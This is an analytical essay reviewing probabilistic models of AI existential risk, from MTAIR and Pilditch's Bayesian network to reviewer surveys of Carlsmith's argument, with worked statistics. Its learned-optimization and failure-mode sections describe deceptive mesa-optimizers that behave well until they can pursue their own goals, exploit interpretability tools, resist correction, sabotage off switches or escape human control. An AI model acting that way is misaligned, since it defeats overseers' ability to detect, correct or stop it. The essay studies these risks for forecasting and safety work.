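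The formula for ambitious projects, used alone, would not make HLMI more likely than not until about 2130. A modeller who trusts the deep learning route could get a date many decades earlier, so the forecast depends heavily on how the model weights its methods. The team planned to set the weights using evidence about which methods have worked for other technologies. It also noted that if hardware drives progress in algorithms, the formula should count doublings of computing power instead of years, which would make HLMI much more likely while computing power is growing quickly.

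This arrangement also leaves a gap in the model, because later modules require the type of HLMI as an input and only the forecast based on the seven routes provides it. The team intended to use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Any run that drew its date from a comparison with past projects would give the later modules a date for HLMI but no description of it. The team asked readers for suggestions.

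### Takeoff and discontinuity

The takeoff module divides the question of whether takeoff will be fast or slow into four. The first two are whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate, and whether capabilities will jump suddenly around the time of HLMI. The other two are how fast the economy will grow afterwards and whether capabilities will be spread over many systems or concentrated in a few.

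The first module's outputs about difficulty enter the model at different points. If improvements are hard around the level of HLMI, a sudden jump is unlikely. An intelligence explosion is unlikely if improvements become rapidly harder beyond that level, or if each new system has to wait for slow experiments. Someone can therefore expect a jump without an explosion, for example if one missing insight produces HLMI almost overnight but every further improvement takes years.

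The answers bear on how much time people have to correct mistakes and on whether one AI could gain a decisive lead over the rest of the world. The summary report also includes the possibility of high-level intelligence that is distributed and not agent-like, which resembles the collection of AI services on Cottier and Shah's map.

### Learned optimization

Cottier wrote the module on mesa-optimization. A mesa-optimizer is a system that has learned during training to search for ways to achieve an objective of its own, which may differ from the one used in training. In the standard example, developers train a program to escape mazes whose only red door is the exit. The program becomes good at finding red doors, which looks like success until it encounters a maze with a red door that isn't the exit.

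The module gives a failure of "inner alignment" when four conditions hold:

1. The HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer behaves well in training, but its objective does not hold up elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is serious enough to be unsafe.
4. People fail to stop the system's deployment.

The first condition depends partly on the kind of HLMI. Deep learning and simulated evolution both search for a system that performs well, so either could produce a mesa-optimizer, while whole brain emulation does not involve such a search. Another naive Bayes classifier adds evidence from current machine learning and from analogies to companies within an economy and to humans as products of natural selection. The second condition has few nodes because the team found little debate about it. Many more objectives match the intended one only in training than match it everywhere.

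Deception affects the last two conditions because it makes the mismatch more dangerous and harder for people to notice in time. A deceptive mesa-optimizer behaves as its trainers want until it can pursue its own objective, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Multiplying separate probabilities for these two conditions would therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose a mesa-optimizer with a mismatched objective has a 50% chance of being deceptive. Suppose also that a deceptive one has a 90% chance of being unsafe and an 80% chance of escaping detection, while for a non-deceptive one the chances are 30% and 20%. The overall probabilities are then 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. The correct probability that it is both unsafe and undetected is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 39%.

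The module mainly follows one paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The team read replies to the paper and alternative accounts but did not model them explicitly. This omission matters for a project about disagreement, because a reader who rejects the paper's way of dividing up the problem can change the probabilities at the module's nodes but has no alternative set of nodes to use.

### Safety research and the two ways to avoid misalignment

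The model represents safety research as factors that reduce the probability of particular failures. In the mesa-optimization module, for example, research on making objectives robust reduces the chance of deception, and interpretability research helps people see what a system is doing. The team allows that interpretability research could also make things worse, since a deceptive system might exploit weaknesses in the tools and give its overseers false confidence.

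The usefulness of a research programme depends on the earlier modules. The date of HLMI determines how much time researchers have, and its kind determines which problems they need to solve. A researcher working on the safety of brain-like AI commented that the value of that agenda depends mostly on whether developers end up with neocortex-like algorithms, and much less on when they do.

The model includes two ways to avoid misaligned HLMI. One is to align HLMI before it arrives, which requires outer alignment (choosing the right training objective), inner alignment (making sure the trained system pursues it) and perhaps foundational research. The other is to correct course during development, for example by building corrigible systems, which let people correct them or switch them off.

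In the module on learned optimization, these two safeguards share a cause of failure, like the two in the toy network, so they could fail together. A failure of inner alignment defeats the attempt to align the system beforehand. It is also one of the ways an HLMI could become incorrigible, which would make correcting course much less likely to work.

### Failure modes

The model has two main outputs. In "catastrophically misaligned HLMI", one system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. "Loss of control" covers gradual failures, including those in which nobody gains such an advantage. ASI-PATH had a branch only for the first of these.

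The second output changes what some earlier answers imply. A person who expects a slow takeoff, with capabilities spread across many companies, has good reason to think that no single AI will take over the world. That would make the catastrophe very unlikely in the ASI-PATH tree, but in the MTAIR model it lowers the probability of one output and leaves open whether people might gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

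### From agent-like AI to catastrophe

Together, the modules describe a path from agent-like AI to catastrophe. An agent with goals has a reason to modify itself or design more capable successors, because greater ability would help it achieve almost any goal. Whether it could do so depends on how hard it is to improve intelligence and whether doing so requires slow experiments. A very fast takeoff would leave less time to correct course and make a decisive advantage easier to gain.

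Without numbers, this path looks as if it makes agency a central crux. The toy network from the start of this account can be used to test that. Suppose an agent-like HLMI would try to improve itself with probability 0.9 and any other kind would be used for this purpose with probability 0.3, since people might direct it to work on AI research. Let such attempts have a 40% chance of working, and let a fast takeoff have a probability of 0.7 if they work and 0.1 if they fail or nobody makes them. The chance of a fast takeoff is then 31.6% with an agent-like HLMI and 17.2% otherwise. In the toy network, catastrophe has a probability of 32.9% after a fast takeoff and 12.6% without one, which gives these totals:

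P(catastrophe | agent-like) = 0.316 × 0.329 + 0.684 × 0.126 = 0.190

P(catastrophe | not agent-like) = 0.172 × 0.329 + 0.828 × 0.126 = 0.161

Two people who completely disagree about agency would differ by only three percentage points, because each uncertain step weakens the effect of the one before. Other numbers would give a bigger gap, but anyone who thinks agency makes a large difference probably also has another path in mind, such as an agent resisting correction whatever the speed of takeoff. Drawing the path lets others ask which one they mean.

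### Claims that support several parts of the argument

The alias nodes show where the same belief affects several parts of the case. The table gives some of the clearest examples.

| Claim | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is easy to improve near the human level | Makes several routes to HLMI easier, and a sudden jump in capabilities more likely |
| The brain has a simple design | Supports the claim above, and gives more weight to two of the anchors for deep learning |
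| Few environments lead to general intelligence | Delays HLMI by simulated evolution and by deep learning |
| Progress in hardware drives progress in algorithms | Changes the deep learning forecast and both forecasts that ignore specific routes |
| Companies or governments race to build HLMI | Raises budgets and speeds up work on algorithms |

The first claim has the widest effects. Someone who accepts it should expect HLMI to arrive both sooner and more abruptly. In this model, short timelines and fast takeoff therefore partly rest on the same belief, though they are often presented as separate reasons for concern. Evidence against that belief would weaken the case for both, and multiplying their individual probabilities would underestimate the chance that they occur together.

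It also matters when comparing forecasts. If three methods predict HLMI by a similar date but all assume that hardware drives algorithms, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

A node can also appear in the model without being a crux for anyone. In the comments, a member of the team wondered whether anyone's forecast depends on the year the current trend in chips ends. The reply was that few people would put it that way, but some expect strong growth for several years and much slower growth afterwards. For them, moving the end date by a few years could change the forecast considerably.

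### What the team put numbers on

Nearly all the numbers the team published in 2021 are in the part about the arrival of HLMI. They include the budget of 1% of GDP, the calculations from past projects and a 9% yearly chance that somebody will propose a new route, based on a count of six routes in 65 years of AI research. The team presented several of these as illustrations or provisional choices and called its list of three past projects a dubious basis for a forecast. The modules on takeoff, learned optimization and failure modes set out relationships, and the 2021–22 work produced no overall probability of catastrophe.

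For the rest of the project, the team planned to ask experts for probabilities, which users could replace with their own. Monte Carlo simulation would then produce results for a chosen group of experts or for a weighted average of them. The team had already tried interviews in which experts sorted ideas into piles. When a reader suggested an interactive version that would recalculate as people changed the inputs, a team member answered that the software could already do this and that the team had built a dashboard for it. The software that accompanied the 2022 report could accept probabilities, but the team had done little of the quantitative work and had not yet begun formal elicitation.

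The model lacked expert estimates, and the team had also not settled on some of the rules a quantitative model needs for combining the inputs at each node. For example, one node represented whether the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the length of the tasks a system must learn. The team did not know how to model the case where computation does not grow in proportion.

The project was meant to expose assumptions to criticism, but its map was also hard to access. One reader searched the posts and the report for the full graph with legible labels and could not find it. According to Analytica, the free edition of the software can run existing models of any size but limits users to creating 100 variables or other objects, so rebuilding a large part of the map would require a paid licence.

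Englander continued the second phase with Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion of Lumina, the company that makes Analytica. They set out to quantify selected forecasts, risks and interventions rather than the whole map.

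## Networks and trees whose builders supplied the numbers

The MTAIR team left most of its probabilities for later, but other builders have published smaller graphs that include numbers or let users enter their own. An early example is the Singularity Institute's (later MIRI's) *Uncertain Future*, a web tool that a small team wrote mainly in the summer of 2008 and released in December 2009. It computed a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI from a user's beliefs about technology.

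*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes the model as a continuous-time Bayes net, a Bayesian network whose variables can change at any moment. The builders fixed the graph, and users entered a probability distribution for each input, such as how long Moore's law would last or how much computing power it would take to model a brain. *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* also outlines questions about whether human-level AI is possible at all, and how a nuclear war or a technology for boosting human intelligence would change when it arrives. Many users found that the storyline they had considered most likely held less than half of their total probability.

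In the tool's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the builders concede that the model treats a user's uncertainties about different inputs as independent. They give the example of an AI that copies the brain, which needs both powerful hardware and good brain scans. If a coarse copy of the brain turned out to be enough, both requirements would be easier to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each requirement has a 20% chance of being met by a given date. The chance of meeting both is 4% if the two are unrelated, but 20% if both depend entirely on whether a coarse copy is enough. The model therefore gives too little probability to both very early AI and long stagnation. The tool ran on Java in the browser, which a commenter in a LessWrong thread on *The Uncertain Future* called "effectively dead" in 2013.

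### Pilditch's network

In autumn 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, ran a prize competition for essays on AI risk. One entry, Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022), contains a Bayesian network with every probability table filled in. Pilditch describes himself as an expert on modelling complex inference problems, not on AI, so he took what numbers he could from Carlsmith and others. He objected to Carlsmith's method because a single chain of probabilities hides causes that affect several links at once.

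The network has eleven yes-or-no nodes. Five have no parents, and Pilditch gave them these probabilities for 2070:

| Node without parents | Meaning | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People have the hardware and money to build an AGI | 65% |
| Design | A viable design exists, with agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
| Opacity | The people deploying the AGI can't recognise its dangerous features | 50% |
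| Susceptibility | The system around the AGI offers enough "levers" to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Blindness | The people deploying the AGI don't understand that system well enough to spot misuse | 40% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points, a form of second-order uncertainty. For feasibility, the range within one standard deviation is roughly 50% to 80%.

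Pilditch organised the five intermediate nodes by analogy with a criminal trial. Three of them are means, motive and opportunity, which a prosecutor tries to show that the accused had. He added existence, because nobody has built the AI yet, and incentive, because people have to want to build and deploy it.

| Group | Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The AGI has misaligned goals | Design, blindness | With a viable design, 80% if the deployers are blind and 60% if not |
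| Opportunity | The AGI can get around human control | Design, blindness | The same as for motive |
| Means | The AGI has enough power to cause a catastrophe | Design, susceptibility | About 100% with both, otherwise zero |
| Incentive | People want to build and deploy the AGI | Opacity, motive, opportunity, means | 1% to 80% |
| Existence | Somebody builds the AGI | Feasibility, design, incentive | If feasible and with a viable design, 95% with an incentive and 50% without |

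The incentive node's probability table has sixteen rows. If the AGI is opaque, the incentive is 80% regardless of its actual features. If people can see those features, the incentive stays at 80% only for an AGI that is aligned, controllable and too weak to cause a catastrophe. It falls to 30% for one that is aligned but powerful and uncontrollable, and to 1% for one that is misaligned and can escape control.

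The final node, catastrophe, requires motive, opportunity, means and existence. When all four hold, its probability is 95% if people have an incentive to deploy the AGI. Without that incentive it is still 10%, because somebody might deploy the AGI by mistake or be deceived by it. The network contains 73 numbers, of which 43 are zeros that follow from requirements like these. Pilditch colour-coded the table entries to show which follow from logic, which come from earlier analyses and which are his own placeholders.

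A simulation runs the network for each year, drawing 10,000 sets of inputs from the distributions. The five starting probabilities rise in straight lines to their 2070 values and keep rising afterwards. The results, with one standard deviation in brackets, are:

| Outcome | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI | 5.61% (± 2.65) | 31.55% (± 10.02) | 58.12% (± 11.63) |
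| Misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe | not reported | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
| The same, assuming somebody builds AGI | not reported | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |

### Where the 1.68% comes from

The central values for 2070 give nearly the same answer by hand:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.016

The first three factors are feasibility, design and susceptibility. The fourth is the probability that the AGI is both misaligned and able to escape control. This joint probability is higher than the product of the two separate probabilities because blindness raises both. The last factor is the probability that people build such a machine anyway and that it causes a catastrophe.

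That last factor is an average of two very different numbers, 73% if the AGI is opaque and 6% if it isn't. The overall risk is therefore about 2.9% with an opaque AGI and 0.2% with a transparent one. A reader could not get this difference from Carlsmith's six numbers, and it would matter to anyone deciding whether to fund interpretability research. But the gap depends heavily on the 1% entry, which assumes that people who know an AGI is misaligned and uncontrollable will almost never want it. If they still wanted it 30% of the time, perhaps because they feared a rival would build it first, the risk with a transparent AGI would be 1.2%.

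The two 65% figures are harder to defend. Carlsmith's single 65% covered both feasibility and design, but Pilditch uses it once for each, with no arrow between them, so both hold in only 42% of cases. If 65% is the chance of both together, the risk by 2070 is 2.4%. General progress in AI would also make both more likely, so it is a common cause of the kind Pilditch warns others about.

Both figures also reflect what Pilditch assumed in 2022. In a later, slightly amended version of the essay, he notes that several inputs have probably risen since the release and rapid development of GPT models, especially the one for feasibility. He dropped the forecast of when AGI will arrive, which had given a 5.61% chance by 2043, and kept his estimate of the risk if it does arrive.

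Even if faster timelines raised feasibility and design to 100%, the network's estimate of the risk by 2070 would be only about 3.7%, because susceptibility stays at 20%. Someone who thinks a capable AGI could find the means it needs in almost any modern society would put susceptibility near 100%, which would raise that estimate to almost 19%. Pilditch gives arguments for both higher and lower susceptibility (growing global connections might raise it, while early accidents might lead countries to separate their systems) and strongly recommends further research on it. Susceptibility also has by far the largest spread relative to its size, so it probably accounts for most of the ± 1.25 around the final result.

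If somebody builds AGI, the risk doesn't depend on feasibility or design, since the network allows AGI only when both hold, so the rise in that risk from 5.32% in 2070 to 11.22% in 2100 must come from the other three inputs. The amended essay presents this accelerating curve as derived from base principles rather than assumed. Multiplying several rising lines does produce a curve, but Pilditch chose to make the lines rise, and he gives reasons why each might not. For instance, better interpretability tools could reduce opacity, and better security tools could reduce blindness.

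### Does adding a parent correct an overestimate?

Before presenting the network, Pilditch uses a small example to argue that simple models go systematically wrong. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible by some date, and that people will build it with probability 80% if it is. The chance that they build it is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. He then adds incentive as a second parent, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, people build it with probability 90% when they have an incentive and 5% when they don't:

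P(built) = 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.168

Pilditch concludes that leaving out the incentive had caused an overestimate, 24% instead of about 17%.

The new numbers don't support this conclusion. They imply their own probability that people build AGI if it is feasible:

P(built | feasible) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

This is 56%, not the 80% he started with. Putting 56% into the simpler model gives 0.3 × 0.56, or 16.8%, the same answer as the larger model. The 80% is inconsistent with the other inputs, because even if people with an incentive were certain to build a feasible AGI, the probability would reach only 62%. Keeping the 80% would require raising the chance of an incentive to about 88%, and the larger model would then give 24% too.

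The gap therefore comes from inconsistent inputs, not from the simpler structure. Adding a parent leaves a node's overall probability unchanged as long as the old number is the correct average of the new ones. Adding one can still be worthwhile, because a person who writes down 80% and later finds that their beliefs about incentives imply 56% has learned that their views conflict. The Uncertain Future's builders wrote that if an estimate of the whole differs wildly from one assembled out of its parts, at least one of them is wrong. The assembled estimate may be the wrong one, since someone's estimate of the whole can draw on information that they left out of the parts.

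In Pilditch's example, the person might have said 80% because they were already imagining a world where companies compete to build AGI. The 60% chance of an incentive would then be the number to revise.

The extra parent matters when it also affects another variable, as takeoff speed did in the toy network. For example, incentive might influence both whether people build AGI and whether they deploy it. Leaving out a shared cause can make the final figure too low or too high.

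### A fault tree with a narrow interval

An unreviewed preprint from June 2026 also takes inputs from Carlsmith but reaches a much higher figure, a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 (90% interval 11.3% to 14.4%). It uses a bowtie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads to one central event and an event tree on the right leads from that event to its consequences.

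The fault tree has six threats: recursive self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment, loss of corrigibility, sabotage of the off switch, and malicious use. Each has a probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. Deceptive alignment has a probability of 20%, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 60% (corrigibility training), 50% (interpretability) and 45% (scalable alignment techniques). Multiplying the four probabilities gives 2.7%. The other five threats contribute between 1.5% and 2.5% each, and all six add up to 12.4%. The preprint also gives every input a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs produces a median of 12.8%.

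An interval of three percentage points is surprisingly narrow, given how widely experts disagree. The preprint cites estimates from 10% to 80% for similar scenarios. Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that the errors in the inputs are unrelated. The barriers and the chosen distributions, which the preprint gives as the explanation, also constrain the outcome.

Suppose, in a simpler case, that an analyst puts a risk at 12%, give or take 2.4 percentage points, and then splits it into six equal paths of 2%, each give or take 0.4. If the errors are independent, an overestimate on one path tends to cancel an underestimate on another, and the total is 12% give or take only about 1. The interval is less than half as wide, though the analyst has learned nothing. If all six estimates are too high or too low together, the total is still 12% give or take 2.4.

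The threats in the preprint are likely to be correlated, because some of them share barriers. Scalable alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the six threats, and limits on computing power are also a barrier against three, with recursive self-improvement in both groups. If alignment techniques work much worse than expected against one threat, they will probably do so against all three. Setting every input to the bottom of its plausible range in the preprint gives a 4.3% chance of losing control, and setting every input to the top gives 30.1%, though neither extreme is likely. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving only the probabilities of the six threats up or down together changes the result to 17.9% or 8.2%, both well outside the supposed 90% interval.

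The input ranges are also judgements, many of them with no direct source. For example, the 60% failure rate for containment is based partly on games in which a person playing an AI tried to persuade a human guard to let it out. A wider input range would widen the result, and the simulation cannot be used to check whether a range is too narrow. The interval also doesn't account for doubt about whether these are the right six threats or whether other barriers exist.

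A more basic problem with the event tree is that the preprint misinterprets its expected severity, 1.85 on a scale up to 10. The formula for this score already multiplies by the 12.8% chance that humans lose control, but the preprint describes the score as the severity if they do, and infers that measures to limit the damage would mostly work. Dividing the score by 12.8% gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. The score is therefore low mostly because the tree gives humans a high chance of keeping control, and it is not evidence that the damage would be small if they lost it.

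The 12.8% is not directly comparable with Pilditch's 1.68%, because losing control need not be an existential catastrophe. In the preprint, the consequence closest to an existential catastrophe is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction. After a loss of control, the three barriers to that outcome all fail about 23% of the time, so its overall probability is roughly 2.9%. Comparing similar outcomes therefore removes much of the apparent disagreement between the two models.

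### The AI Safety Camp tree

Pilditch and the preprint each offer one set of numbers. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants work on research projects together, built a web tool that leaves the numbers to the user, as The Uncertain Future had done. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, wanted a structure that people with any view of AI could accept. They concluded that every part of it had to be a mathematical statement, and based the tree on this identity:

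P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

E is the danger, for example an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and A is a class of possible worlds. The tree first separates worlds where AI makes E more likely from worlds where it doesn't. It then divides the first group by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several. Single-AI worlds are divided by whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing and, if it has one, by whether it expects the danger to occur. The user enters the probability of E at each of the five end points.

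In a follow-up post, the team describes the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive. In standard probability theory, they can be both only if one of them has a probability of zero. If a user gives 60% to danger from a single AI and 40% to danger from several, independence would imply a 24% chance that both hold, but the tree's definitions allow only one to hold, so the chance is zero. The team also notes in the post that raising the probability of one branch lowers the others, which means the branches are dependent.

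The claim makes sense if it is about the numbers rather than the branches. A user can enter any probability that danger from a single AI ends in catastrophe without limiting what they can enter for danger from several AIs. No combination of the two numbers is contradictory, so optimists and pessimists can use the same tree. But a user's uncertainty about one number may still be related to their uncertainty about the other. Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is will tend to be too optimistic about both or too pessimistic about both.

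The tool can handle such doubts in a "worst case" mode, which takes the extremes of every range, or an "independent" mode, which runs a Monte Carlo simulation that varies each input separately. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend the independent mode. Suppose a user splits the AI-driven worlds 60–40 as above and gives each branch a 20% chance of catastrophe, with a range from 10% to 30%. The worst-case mode gives 10% to 30% for AI-driven worlds as a whole, while the independent mode gives roughly 13% to 27%. The wider range is correct for someone whose only serious doubt is about alignment in general. The difference grows with more branches, as it does in the preprint.

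The tree is more useful for comparing people. Its crux analysis replaces one person's number with another's, one node at a time, to show how the total changes. In the team's example, two people put the chance of catastrophe from several AIs at 10% and 15%. Adopting the higher number would raise the first person's total by 2.2 percentage points, and adopting the lower one would reduce the second person's by 2.4. The effects differ because the second person thinks a world with that kind of danger is slightly more likely. Agreeing on one node can also move two totals further apart, if the person who is more pessimistic overall adopts the other's number on the one node where they had been more optimistic. The tool also includes ready-made views for prominent figures, but an AI generated these from public statements and the figures have not endorsed them.

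Herrington and colleagues report that they had been assuming dangerous AIs would want the harm they cause. Trying to divide up the possibilities as they built the tree made them take more seriously the chance that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI makes a terrible mistake.

Commenters were less sure that the splits were the right ones. Two thought that whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe was irrelevant to how likely a catastrophe is. A team member replied that "AI" includes simple systems, such as a missile detector that a nuclear-armed state trusts to order retaliation, and that these pose a different kind of danger. But even a valid split doesn't change a user's forecast if they think catastrophe is equally likely on both sides of it.

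Other people would divide the subject differently. *Map of AI Futures* is an interactive flowchart that also lets users set conditional probabilities, though its creator warns that the results are highly speculative. Even within the AI Safety Camp project, members made several versions. In *Are we locked into p doom*, a participant recalls one that began with the node "Dangerous AI occurs" and had a dozen nodes about the capacity of models but only two about the outside world. Those two were arguably already certain, so there was little point in assigning them probabilities.

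The commenters also asked for questions missing from the published tree, including whether takeoff will be fast, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Each affects the danger from both a single AI and several AIs. The toy network had a single node for takeoff speed, but a tree cannot represent a shared cause as a single node. The user would have to enter the chance of a fast takeoff separately under each of the four AI-driven end points, or account for it implicitly in the four probabilities of catastrophe.

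## One model run with many reviewers' estimates

Comparing people's estimates works best when they have all answered the same questions, as a dozen people did for Carlsmith's argument. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to read his report and give their own probabilities for its six premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. Most of the reviewers were AI safety researchers or philosophers. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public.

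The table gives their answers in percent. The last column is each reviewer's own overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which did not have to equal the product of the other six.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | Great damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Own overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
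| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | blank | 95 | blank | blank | blank | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
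| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | blank | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | blank | over 80 | under 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.001 |

The reviewers' estimates are rough. Open Philanthropy described the claims as imprecisely defined in the form the reviewers filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and asked only for a loose sense of each reviewer's view.

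*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents an Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument that takes these answers as inputs. The work was part of the second phase of the MTAIR project, which included two people from Lumina, the company that makes Analytica. The article recommends the software warmly, and Lumina has a commercial interest in it, but the results don't depend on which program does the arithmetic. The team hoped a shared model could break a deadlock, as one had in California, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Nobody can yet test most of Carlsmith's premises, however, whereas people could go and study the platforms.

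The model has about 150 objects, but its core only multiplies six probabilities. Users can set these probabilities with sliders, select any reviewer's answers, or compare several people's answers side by side.

### Where the 9.15% comes from

The article gives the median among the reviewers as 9.15%. That sounds as if half of them came out above 9.15%, but only four of the twelve did, and the middle of the last column lies between 2% and 3.5%. The model seems instead to take the middle answer to each question and multiply those. Doing this by hand without Levinstein's late review gives almost the same figure:

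0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.64 × 0.57 × 0.8 = 0.091

The result is so much higher than the middle reviewer's total because the sceptics object to different steps. Wallace gives APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, Thorstad gives the alignment premise 0.1%, and the anonymous engineer gives great damage 10%. Each of these answers keeps that reviewer's total low but barely affects the median for its question, because most of the others gave higher numbers. The 9.15% is therefore the total for an imaginary reviewer who gives the median answer to every question.

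An overall estimate can also be higher than the product of the answers to the individual questions. Carlsmith later added that 21 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) answered nearly the same questions in 2023. Their median answers multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%.

### Fitting a distribution to the disagreement

A single median hides the fact that the reviewers' totals range from almost nothing to 77%. The model therefore replaces each of the six probabilities with a distribution over probabilities, a form of second-order uncertainty that the team calls meta-uncertainty. It does this in four steps for each question:

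1. It converts every reviewer's answer p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An answer of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2.
2. It calculates the variance of these log odds across the reviewers.
3. It takes a normal distribution with that variance and centres it on the log odds of the middle answer.
4. It converts this distribution back into probabilities, which gives a logit-normal distribution that always stays between 0 and 1.

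A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each of the six distributions and multiplies them.

Ten reviewers gave an exact figure for disempowerment, with a median of 57%. Their log odds have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so one standard deviation either side of the median spans 12% to 93%. More than half of the variance comes from Thorstad's answer of 0.5%, and without it the standard deviation would be 1.4. Very small probabilities have a lot of influence in log odds, where going from 1% to 0.5% is as large a change as going from 50% to 67%.

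Users can also centre the distributions on one reviewer's answers, or on their own, and keep the spread of the whole group. The team argues that uncertainty about one's own beliefs may not seem far-fetched here, because there is almost no historical precedent. It suggests reading the spread as how far those beliefs might move with new information, and says that anyone who has to make a decision can replace the distribution with its mean.

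In the article's examples, about half of the simulated totals are below 1% and about 5% are above 27%. The article describes these as shares of expert opinion, but among the nine reviewers who answered all six questions with exact numbers, the median product is 3.5% and two of the nine are above 27%. The simulation draws each answer separately, so it rarely produces a set of answers like Kokotajlo's or Lifland's, which were high on every question.

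### Froolow's 1.6%

A health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow had already run a similar analysis on a larger group in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in the same Future Fund competition as Pilditch's network. Froolow used a version of Carlsmith's questions to survey 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. Froolow assumed that somebody invents AGI, set no deadline for the catastrophe and excluded cases in which people deliberately tell the AGI to do something catastrophic, so the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

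Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. For each question, a simulation picked one person's answer at random, and it then multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds gave the headline figure of 1.6%, and Froolow concluded that people who study AI risk systematically overestimate it.

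The essay's explanation of the low results is correct but incomplete. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% would leave the total unchanged. One low answer makes the total low however high the others are, so most of the simulated totals are small.

The probability of catastrophe, however, depends on all the simulated totals. The 5% of results at 50% or higher alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, which is already more than 1.6%. The plain average of all the results is about 9.7%. This differs from 18.7% for another reason. The averages in the survey table were also geometric means of the odds, which are higher than plain averages when most answers are high and a few are very low.

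Each of Froolow's simulated totals combines answers from up to six people, so the totals are not anyone's forecasts. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds, often with good results, but they use it to pool different people's forecasts. When Froolow asked the 42 respondents directly for their overall probability, the average was 23.2%.

### The mean and the median

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces Froolow's effect with Carlsmith's numbers. The team kept Carlsmith's six probabilities as medians and gradually widened the distributions around them. With no second-order uncertainty, the result is Carlsmith's 5%. As the uncertainty grows, the median result falls to about 0.75%. It would be strange if this drop meant the danger was smaller, because then knowing less about the risk would reduce it.

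For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two unrelated conditions, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely. The table lists the four equally likely cases.

| First condition | Second condition | Chance that both hold | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
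| **Mean** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Median** | | **0.09** | **0.91** |

Without second-order uncertainty, each condition would have a probability of 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding this uncertainty leaves the mean at 0.25 but lowers the median to 0.09. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, or which bets to accept, should use the mean, because a quarter of such situations would end in catastrophe.

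The last column shows the reverse argument, in which catastrophe follows unless both conditions hold. The mean is 0.75 and the median rises to 0.91, so the same uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the reviewers, thinks of the problem this way, with several things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Anyone who reports medians can therefore get a lower or higher risk from the same beliefs by rephrasing the argument.

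The mean stays the same because of an identity that follows from the definition of covariance:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E stands for the average, and the covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together and zero when they are unrelated. When the estimates are unrelated, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, however wide the distributions are. The same holds for six factors if they are all independent.

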